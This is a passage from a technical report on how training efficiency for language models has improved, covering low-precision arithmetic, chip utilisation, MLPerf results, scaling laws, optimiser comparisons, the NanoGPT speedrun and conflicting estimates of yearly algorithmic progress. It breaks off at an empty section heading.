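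The gap in loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training seems to be smaller for larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that 4-bit training gave a loss less than 1% higher than 16-bit training for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, and less than 0.6% higher for one that uses 8 billion. Nvidia then trained two much larger models mostly in 4 bits. The model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has 120 billion parameters, uses 12 billion per token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. The model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion, uses 55 billion per token and was trained on 20 trillion.

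For the Ultra model, Nvidia estimated the gap by copying the model at three points, training each copy in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens and comparing the losses. The gap averaged less than 0.4%. Based on the measurements for MXFP4, closing it would take about 13% more tokens, and probably more in such a long run, where additional text lowers the loss more slowly. The copies also started from parameters produced by 4-bit training, so a full 16-bit run might have reached a lower loss.

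| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Tokens | Main format | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test models | 16 and 230 billion | not given | 8-bit | under 0.25% | 16-bit twins |
| Nvidia's 12B model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 4-bit | just over 1.5% at the end | 8-bit twin |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | 4-bit | under 0.4% on average | short 16-bit branches |

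Training of the Ultra model also diverged at one point, and a copy running in 16 bits diverged in the same way. The 4-bit arithmetic was therefore probably not the immediate cause, although the model had been trained with it up to then.

Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips that 4-bit training requires. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's method and 0.59% with an improved one. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several methods on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger runs. DeepSeek has been more cautious. It rounds the experts' parameters to 4 bits late in training, to make the finished model cheaper to run, but converts them back to 8 bits for the training computation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

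### Utilisation in large runs

The runs described so far achieved between 21% and 56% of the chips' 16-bit peak. Smaller number formats make these percentages harder to compare because they raise a chip's peak rate. DeepSeek reported that the main training of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.7 million chip-hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak rates as the H100. By the 6ND rule, each chip averaged about 343 × 10^12 FLOP per second, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak.

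Nvidia's recent work on the same model gives a good picture of what holds utilisation down. In its account of MLPerf Training 6.0, the June 2026 round of the benchmark, Nvidia lists the improvements it made and how much each one sped up training:

| Cause of lost time | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips waited for instructions from an ordinary processor, and small steps made extra trips to memory | Schedule the work on the chips and fuse the small steps with matrix products | over 8% |
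| Chips waited for tokens on their way to experts on other chips | Send tokens while computing | 8% |
| Assigning tokens to experts took many small kernels | Fuse these kernels and use 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers | 5% |
| Some groups of layers took longer than others and held up the rest | Divide the layers more evenly | 4% |

Together these gains come to about 27%. The first change made GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, 93% faster, presumably because overhead takes up a larger share of a small model's run time.

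### Separating software from hardware in MLPerf

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. Comparing results on the same chip isolates the effect of software. Nvidia reports that its public training software raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip in three months, a gain of 27%. Utilisation rose from 29% to 37% of the chip's 8-bit peak, which is about 4,500 × 10^12 FLOP per second. These figures come from two versions of Nvidia's software, not two official MLPerf rounds. The model was also new to the benchmark, so the first version probably left more room for improvement than mature code would.

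Comparing chips within one round gives an estimate of the hardware gain, though differences in software can still affect the result. Wccftech, a technology news site, lists times for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in round 6.0. Eight GB300 chips took 63.5 minutes and eight of the older GB200 chips took 82.2 minutes, so the GB300 was 1.29 times as fast. With 64 chips, it was 1.33 times as fast. The ratio was 1.93 with 32 chips, but doubling the GB200 chips from 16 to 32 cut the time by only a fifth, so the software for the 32-chip GB200 entry was probably poorly tuned.

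The two effects are harder to separate across chip generations. In the 2025 round, Nvidia reported that the GB300 trained the largest Llama 3.1 model more than four times as fast as the same number of H100-generation chips. The newer system used 4-bit numbers, with a peak of 15 × 10^15 FLOP per second, more than seven times the H100's 8-bit peak. If the older system ran mostly in 8 bits, the benchmark speedup was a little over half the increase in peak rate, even with improved software.

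Benchmark runs are also easier to keep efficient than real training runs. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 entry in round 6.0 took two minutes on 8,192 chips, or about 276 chip-hours, so it was less likely to lose time to failures and restarts than a run that lasts for weeks.

### The ceiling on systems efficiency

The example run, which uses 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 16,384 chips, shows how large these gains can be. For the 8-bit rows, the peak rate is assumed to double to 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip.

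| Format and utilisation | Length of the run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% | 11.1 days | 4.4 million |
| 16-bit, 55% | 8.1 days | 3.2 million |
| 8-bit, only matrix products faster (31%) | 7.2 days | 2.8 million |
| 8-bit, 40% | 5.6 days | 2.2 million |
| 8-bit, 55% | 4.0 days | 1.6 million |
| 16-bit, 100% | 4.5 days | 1.8 million |

Raising utilisation from 40% to 55% saves about 27% of the chip-hours. Switching to 8 bits halves the chip-hours only if everything else in the run also becomes twice as fast. If matrix products take 70% of the time and nothing else speeds up, the run takes 7.2 days. It would probably take between 5.6 and 7.2 days, because 8-bit numbers also reduce memory traffic and some of the communication between chips.

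Better software in the same number format cannot speed up a run beyond the last row, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% with schoolbook multiplication. A run already at 55% can therefore become at most 1.8 times as fast, and in practice closer to 1.5 times, because even matrix products run alone do not reach the chip's peak speed.

The savings from smaller number formats will run out too. Going from 16 bits to 4 halves the size of each number twice, and it can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. Training already shows signs of problems at 4 bits. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that 7% of the model's parameters were receiving corrections of exactly zero by the end of training. In a test on a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero corrections as 16-bit training over the same number of tokens, and the number returned to normal when Nvidia switched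 back to 16 bits.

Most gains from smaller formats also require new chips. The A100 has no matrix units for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the H100 has none for 4-bit ones. A developer with H100s can adopt a better attention kernel within days, but has to buy or rent newer chips to get the speedup from 4-bit arithmetic.

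## Reaching the same capability with less computation

Algorithmic progress reduces the nominal FLOP needed to reach a given capability, whereas better kernels and smaller number formats let chips complete the same nominal FLOP faster. Unlike gains in utilisation, gains from algorithmic progress have no obvious ceiling, because no one knows how little computation a given capability needs. Estimates of the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 range from about 3,000 to 22,000 times.

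### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text. The team behind Chinchilla published the best-known one in 2022. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the loss is

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69.

The first term falls as the model has more parameters, and the second falls as it trains on more text. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains for any model because no one can predict text perfectly.

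If training to a given loss takes C FLOP with the old method and C′ FLOP with the new one, the innovation's compute-equivalent gain is C / C′.

The formula is enough to work out the effect of one past change in how developers divide computation between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on larger models. The Chinchilla team found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) contains formulas for both rules, which give the following figures for a budget of 10^23 FLOP.

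| | 2020 rule | Chinchilla balance |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 222 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Tokens | 75 billion | 380 billion |
| Loss due to limited parameters | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Total loss | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Computation | 10^23 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

The gain is about 7.3. The larger model is trained on so little text that most of its parameters add almost nothing. Avoiding this extreme matters much more than finding the exact balance between parameters and text. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 65 in the table, but a ratio of 20 would take only about a tenth more computation here.

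The rebalancing is a scale-dependent innovation, because the gain grows with the size of the run. By the same formulas, the gain is a factor of 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.8 at 10^21, 7.3 at 10^23 and 46 at 10^25. Kaplan's team had tested small models, for which the two rules agree, and the error grew as developers applied the rule to larger budgets. The real gain was probably smaller than these figures, because it is unclear which rule, if any, the developers of many models followed.

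### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and stores what it retains from earlier tokens in a fixed-length list of numbers. A transformer's attention step gives each token direct access to all earlier ones, so the model makes better use of long texts. A transformer also processes all the tokens of a text at once, which keeps chips busier, but this section does not count that systems gain.

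Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use the translation results in the original transformer paper to estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 20 to 50. The lower figure comes from English–German translation, where a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP outperformed the best earlier system, which had taken 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or 23 times as much. Both figures are probably too high, because they compare a single transformer with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Ensembles use a lot of computation for a small improvement.

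Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gap changes with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate, the size of each update step, for both. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a curve to the best results at each budget C:

- modern transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093
- transformer with components from 2017: 74.9 × C^−0.089
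- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The two transformer curves fall at almost the same rate, while the LSTM curve falls more slowly. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

When the curves have different slopes, the gain also depends on which run is held fixed. A 2017-style transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a large run in 2023, using about 230 times less computation. But if the transformer were trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times more to match it. Gundlach and colleagues' totals for 2023 correspond to the larger figure.

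### Small improvements to the transformer

Developers have changed many parts of the transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, to measure what each change contributes. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | What the component does | Gain |
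|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each step instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Turns the calculated corrections into parameter updates | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Applies a curved function between matrix products | 1.17 |
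| A different learning-rate schedule | Lowers the learning rate during training | under 1.05 |

The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Based on the separate tests, reverting four components together should have made the model 3.55 times less efficient, but the fitted curves gave a factor of 1.33. For the change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting a component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T did because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test overstates how much the new engine contributed.

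The strength of this effect is uncertain. A footnote in the paper reports that the four components give 2.7 when calculated from individual training runs, compared with 1.33 from fitted curves. The higher figure is still below 3.55, but much closer to it.

Sanderson and colleagues tested similar changes on larger models, versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They call an innovation compute-independent if its gain is about the same at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps mainly at large scale.

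| Change | Expected type | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention lets all of a layer's attention heads share one set of keys and values, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the small model worse and had almost no net effect on the larger one. FlashAttention leaves the calculation unchanged, so it hardly affects the gain, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

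The experiment is better evidence that gains depend on scale than that the classification is right. The changes classified as scale-independent lost about half their combined gain when the model doubled in size. The two gains just below 1 for the larger model are also doubtful, because the paper lists a lower loss for both methods than for the unmodified model, which by the paper's own definition should give a gain of at least 1. All runs stopped after 50,000 steps, while full training of this model takes about 600,000.

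### Adding up a decade of progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 published test results and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved every eight to nine months since 2012. At that rate, the same performance needed about 22,000 times less computation by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations that produced this reduction.

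At small scale, they could not explain the full gain. They measured a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying that by other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

At the larger budgets of 2023, their extrapolation accounts for most of it:

| Source | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total |
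|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 rule for model size | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The scale-invariant changes the team tested give a combined gain of less than tenfold at any scale.

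A developer who never increased its training compute would have seen much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold over the decade at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in hardware. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold for developers whose training compute grew with the field and 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

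The total of 3,360 is fragile because it relies on extending the curves to a budget tens of thousands of times larger than that of the biggest experiment. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930. Better settings for large LSTMs could also narrow their gap with transformers, since few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs up. The share due to the two large changes is more robust, staying above half in all these variations.

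### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models save computation because they use only a small fraction of their parameters to process each token, though all the parameters help lower the loss.

Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2, based on several comparisons at equal computation. Sanderson and colleagues give a factor of 7, from Google's Switch Transformer, and a factor of 11, from a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with the largest Llama 3 model, which took 11 times as many chip-hours to train. The factor of 11 also reflects DeepSeek's other innovations, its 8-bit arithmetic and its different training data, so it is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts alone.

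Forethought argues that the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with scale. It cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates are hard to reconcile in size, since the larger one is for the smaller budget, but in both studies the gain rises with the budget. If this is right, mixture-of-experts belongs with the scale-dependent changes. Even at a gain of 2 times, including it would raise the scale-dependent share of Gundlach and colleagues' total from 88% to about 97%.

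Training time also falls less than FLOP does, because all the experts take up memory and need heavy communication between chips, as in ByteDance's model.

### Optimisers and the importance of the baseline

AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), scales the correction for each parameter separately. Muon adjusts the corrections for a whole parameter matrix together. A few patterns usually dominate these corrections, so Muon uses repeated matrix products to bring all the patterns to about the same strength, which lets the model learn the weaker ones too. Each step takes slightly more computation, but the model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

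Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found much smaller gains over AdamW than the twofold speedup that papers on new optimisers often claim. They adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until the loss stopped improving, then calculated how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

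Much of the claimed advantage of newer optimisers over AdamW came from badly tuned baselines. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and raising the learning rate alone made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Compared with well-tuned AdamW, the best optimisers, including Muon, trained the smallest models 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model only about 1.1 times as fast.

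That last gain may lower the cost of training only slightly. Wen and colleagues measured it in tokens, and optimisers like Muon can add up to 10% to the time each step takes. The 1.2-billion-parameter model also did no better on ten tests when trained with Muon, averaging 66.98% compared with 67.15% for AdamW. Extended to 7 billion parameters, the fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

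Other researchers dispute this decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that Muon and two similar optimisers remain about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if some settings are adjusted for the model's width. In particular, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, should be weaker in wider models. Without these adjustments, the gain disappears as the model grows.

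*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranks the optimisers differently, with two refinements of AdamW, AdEMAMix and MARS, performing best at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, because the benchmark's experiments mostly used much smaller batches for tuning, which favour methods that average out noise. They also point to less thorough tuning at that model size.

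None of these comparisons goes beyond 1.4 billion parameters. Kimi K2, a much larger model, used a variant of Muon. This shows that the method works at that size, but not how much computation it saved. For now, 1.1 to 1.4 times is a reasonable range for the speedup, and a claim of 2 times probably comes from comparing against a weak baseline.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. The first model had 124 million parameters, as many as the smallest GPT-2. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the contest as a small-scale version of research on pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text.

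The contest's log, *modded-nanogpt*, records what changed with each new record. These are the first five:

| Change | Time (minutes) | Speed-up | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 45 | | |
| Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43 | tuning and architecture |
| Muon | 24.9 | 1.26 | optimiser |
| Improved Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 | optimiser |
| Padded vocabulary table, a new activation function and others | 15.2 | 1.47 | systems and architecture |

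Together, these changes made training about three times as fast. The two Muon entries combine for a 1.41-fold speedup, which is close to the gain Wen and colleagues measured on small models and accounts for about a third of the total on a logarithmic scale. The last entry combines a new activation function, which changes the model, with padding the vocabulary table to a rounder size, which suits the chip's matrix units.

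By January 2025 the record was about 3 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the main changes up to that point. The systems changes included 8-bit arithmetic in the final layer and a faster way of exchanging corrections between chips. The architectural changes included shortcuts between distant layers and attention windows, which limit how far back attention reaches from each token. Wang (2026) reported in a social media post that the record fell to 77 seconds in June 2026, 35 times as fast as the starting code.

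Most of this speed-up must come from doing less computation. The starting code trained on about 10 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 124 million × 10 billion = 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. In 45 minutes, eight H100s could perform at most 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so utilisation was already about 35%, and perfect software could have made the run at most 2.9 times as fast. The remaining factor of at least 12 had to come from using fewer FLOP, apart from whatever 8-bit arithmetic contributed. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, which used AI systems to estimate the FLOP of each record run, also finds that the savings in computation closely track the savings in time.

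Separating the optimiser from the architecture is harder, because the value of each change depends on what came before it. *modded nanogpt remixed* rearranges the contest's changes to test them in a cleaner order. A modern transformer with a tuned Adam optimiser takes 10 minutes 15 seconds, and the same model with Muon takes 6 minutes 7 seconds. The 35-fold speed-up then divides into three parts:

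- 4.4 times from a modern architecture, better tuning and systems changes
- 1.7 times from Muon
- 4.7 times from everything added since, including later refinements of Muon

Some of these methods also work on a larger model. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who wrote the speedrun's starting code, on the cost of matching the full GPT-2. OpenAI's 2019 run took 5,376 chip-hours on Google's TPU v3 and cost about $43,000. Karpathy's own code, which borrows many speedrun methods, achieves a slightly better score in about 24 chip-hours on H100s, for about $73. An H100 has about eight times the peak rate of a TPU v3, which accounts for part of the 221-fold reduction in chip-hours. Better methods, better data and higher utilisation together account for the remaining factor of about 27.

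These models are still tiny by current standards, and contestants choose changes that work for one model, one text collection and one target. Wen and colleagues' results show that such gains can shrink quickly.

### Better training data

A model learns more from a clear explanation than from a page of spam, so it can need fewer tokens when the text is better. Developers improve the text by removing duplicates, extracting it more cleanly, and training small models to select useful pages.

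Patel and Han compared data with other improvements by combining training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They tested models trained with up to 10^19 FLOP on ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better recipes.

As with the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total by about a factor of three. The separate gains multiply to 44-fold, but the newest recipe and newest data together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The article concludes that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because adding their separate effects on the test scores explains 88% of the variation. However, independent effects on scores need not multiply when converted into computation.

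Gundlach and colleagues could not have measured most of the gain from better training data, because they trained and tested every model on the same web text, and better data mainly helps models answer questions and do tasks. They included a factor of 3 for data, taken from the literature, in their small-scale total but left data out of their large-scale total.

The benefit of filtering training data may shrink with scale. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so the quality of its text matters more than it does for a large model, which can absorb more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering falls as computation grows, until training on all the text works best.

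Part of the gain may also come from training data that more closely resembles the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that Qwen3 trained on vast amounts of synthetic data (text written by AI models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2, an older model, trained mostly on ordinary web pages. It would probably do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no one tests. Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, so their factor of 12 does not show how much it adds.

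### Distillation and post-training

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model. The teacher can provide a probability for every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only which token came next, so the student gets more information per token.

Whether distillation saves computation depends on whether the teacher's computation is counted. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion parameters guides a student with 7 billion. Training the student takes 6 × 7 billion = 42 billion FLOP per token, and running the teacher takes another 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion. Even without counting the teacher's own training, distillation saves computation only if the student needs less than a quarter as many tokens as it would without a teacher. Each student takes less computation if the developer stores the teacher's output and uses it for several students.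 Distillation also requires a teacher that already has the capability, so it mainly makes catch-up progress cheaper.

The largest recent gain from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, has come from reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, which they learn to do partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the change to reasoning models improved capability as much as using about 10 times more computation in pretraining would have. However, reasoning models use more computation for every answer.

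Forethought considers it likely that this gain also grows with scale. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. In 100 attempts, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time produces about 10 correct solutions, while one that solves it 0.01% of the time will usually produce none. However, no one has measured this gain at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining.

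### What small experiments can miss

In small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han, the combined gain from several innovations was smaller than the product of their separate gains, so separate tests didn't underestimate them. Separate tests are more likely to do so at large scale, because some changes, such as moving the normalisation step, also stop long runs from diverging. This benefit doesn't appear in a small run that would have succeeded anyway. In a large run, the old method might never reach the target loss, and then the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

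A more serious gap is that these experiments use only public methods. Even in the speedrun, many of the changes behind the 20% improvement of 2025 had appeared nowhere except in the contest's own files, and AI companies presumably keep far more to themselves. The 6.5-fold difference between 3,360 and 22,000 doesn't show how much the known innovations leave out, because the larger figure also comes from published models. Gundlach and colleagues mention a correction for selection bias that could lower the larger figure by about a factor of ten, which would eliminate the difference.

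Testing ideas only on small models can also lead a company to reject good ones. Multi-query attention made Sanderson and colleagues' 50-million-parameter model worse, but PaLM and other large models used it.

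## Measured rates of algorithmic progress and why they disagree

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from a factor of about 1.6 a year to a factor of 60. If reaching a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, in two years it would take 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the lowest rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the highest. Some of this spread is statistical uncertainty, but much of it is because researchers measure different things.

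### Retraining old and new models

The most direct method is to train old and new designs and compare how much computation each needs for the same result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in 2020 for image classifiers, which recognise what a picture shows. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 open-source models and found that matching AlexNet, a landmark classifier, took 44 times less computation than it had in 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7 times a year.

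This result depends on the target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little extra computation, so newer designs look only slightly better. A harder target makes the gain look larger.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun and earlier versions of GPT-2 to estimate algorithmic progress in language models. With model size and training text held fixed, it estimates a rate of 1.6× per year from 2019 to 2026. Adding a rough estimate of the gains from better text and better use of it raises the rate to 2.2× per year.

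Even these controlled measurements differ. The speedrun rate would give a total gain of 6.8 times from 2019 to 2023, while the component tests by Gundlach and colleagues predict 2.85 times. The speedrun's narrow target probably inflates its gains, but the component tests may also have left out some innovations.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Retraining large models is expensive, so most researchers analyse published results instead. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in 2022. *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

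The method starts from the Chinchilla scaling law but replaces the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" values that grow over time:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × years), D_eff = D × exp(g_D × years)

E is the irreducible loss, and the constants and the growth rates g_N and g_D take the values that best fit the published results. If g_N is 0.5, for example, a model performs as well as one from a year earlier with 1.65 times as many parameters. Computation is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows by a factor of exp(g_N + g_D) a year.

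The computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The split of this gain between parameters and data is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, explains that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse which of the two contributed more, although the total was more stable.

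*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the study's interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for its range of 2 to 6 times a year, so it probably uses this interval. But the conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* widened the interval to 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year. The safety report's range therefore understates the uncertainty, and it covers only pretraining up to 2023.

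Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a related method on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how a model's score on MMLU-Pro depended on its training computation, developer and release period. With developer and computation held equal, models from the last period scored as well as models from the first period would have with 7.5 times as much computation. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is about 3.5-fold per year.

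### Comparing models through a capability index

A single benchmark covers only a few years, because new models soon score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Because the benchmarks share many models, the fit puts all of them on one scale, even models that never took the same test.

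The team then related capability to training computation F:

capability = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying computation by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

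*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, makes a similar calculation using METR's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. It finds a rate of algorithmic progress of 3.5× per year.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper uses an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, it tracks the least computation any model had used to reach that level and fits a line to these records over time. The median rate across score levels is 16× per year, and a weighted average is about 60×. Taking other research into account, the author expects about 20×.

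Ho's 2026 review informally estimates algorithmic progress at about tenfold a year, including gains from post-training. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no newer estimate as of November 2026.

| Estimate | Data | Period | Times a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 15 rebuilt image classifiers | 2012 to about 2019 | 1.7 | none quoted |
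| Erdil and Besiroglu | published image classifiers | decade to 2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3, later 1.5–64 |
| *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* | GPT-2-sized models | 2019–2026 | 1.6, or 2.2 with data | none given |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | models with METR time horizons | up to 2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 |
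| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | up to 80 models per score level | 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–200 around its author's 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 language models | 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | none given |
| Epoch AI | review of other estimates | early 2026 | 10 | 2–50 |

The intervals are not directly comparable because the ranges around the estimates of 20 and 10 are personal 80% ranges, while the range of 1 to 50 combines separate intervals for the three Llama generations.

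### Two rates from the same index

Ho and colleagues' index shows how strongly the result depends on one assumption. The best available models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. The paper's figures imply that the computation used to train them grew about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the fivefold growth in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The yearly gain from better methods is then

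exp(0.55 / k) / 4.5.

The numerator is the growth in computation that would have been needed to produce the whole gain without better methods. Dividing it by the actual growth in computation leaves the part of the gain due to algorithms and data.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Growth in computation equivalent to 0.55 units | Gain from better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama generations, averaged | 0.168 | 26 | 5.9 |
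| All models together | 0.22 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 only | 0.12 | 98 | 22 |

These results closely match the paper's rates of 6, 2.7 and 20. Every row uses the same capability scores and growth in computation, and only k differs. Because k is in the exponent, raising it by less than a third cuts the rate by more than half.

The lower rate, 2.7, is probably an underestimate. Larger models are on average newer, so they also benefit from better methods. Fitting one line through all the models counts part of that benefit as an effect of computation, which makes k too high. Comparing models within one generation avoids this problem, but Ho and colleagues had only four models in each of three generations. They could not explain why k was so much lower for Llama 3.1.

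### Why algorithms and computation are hard to separate

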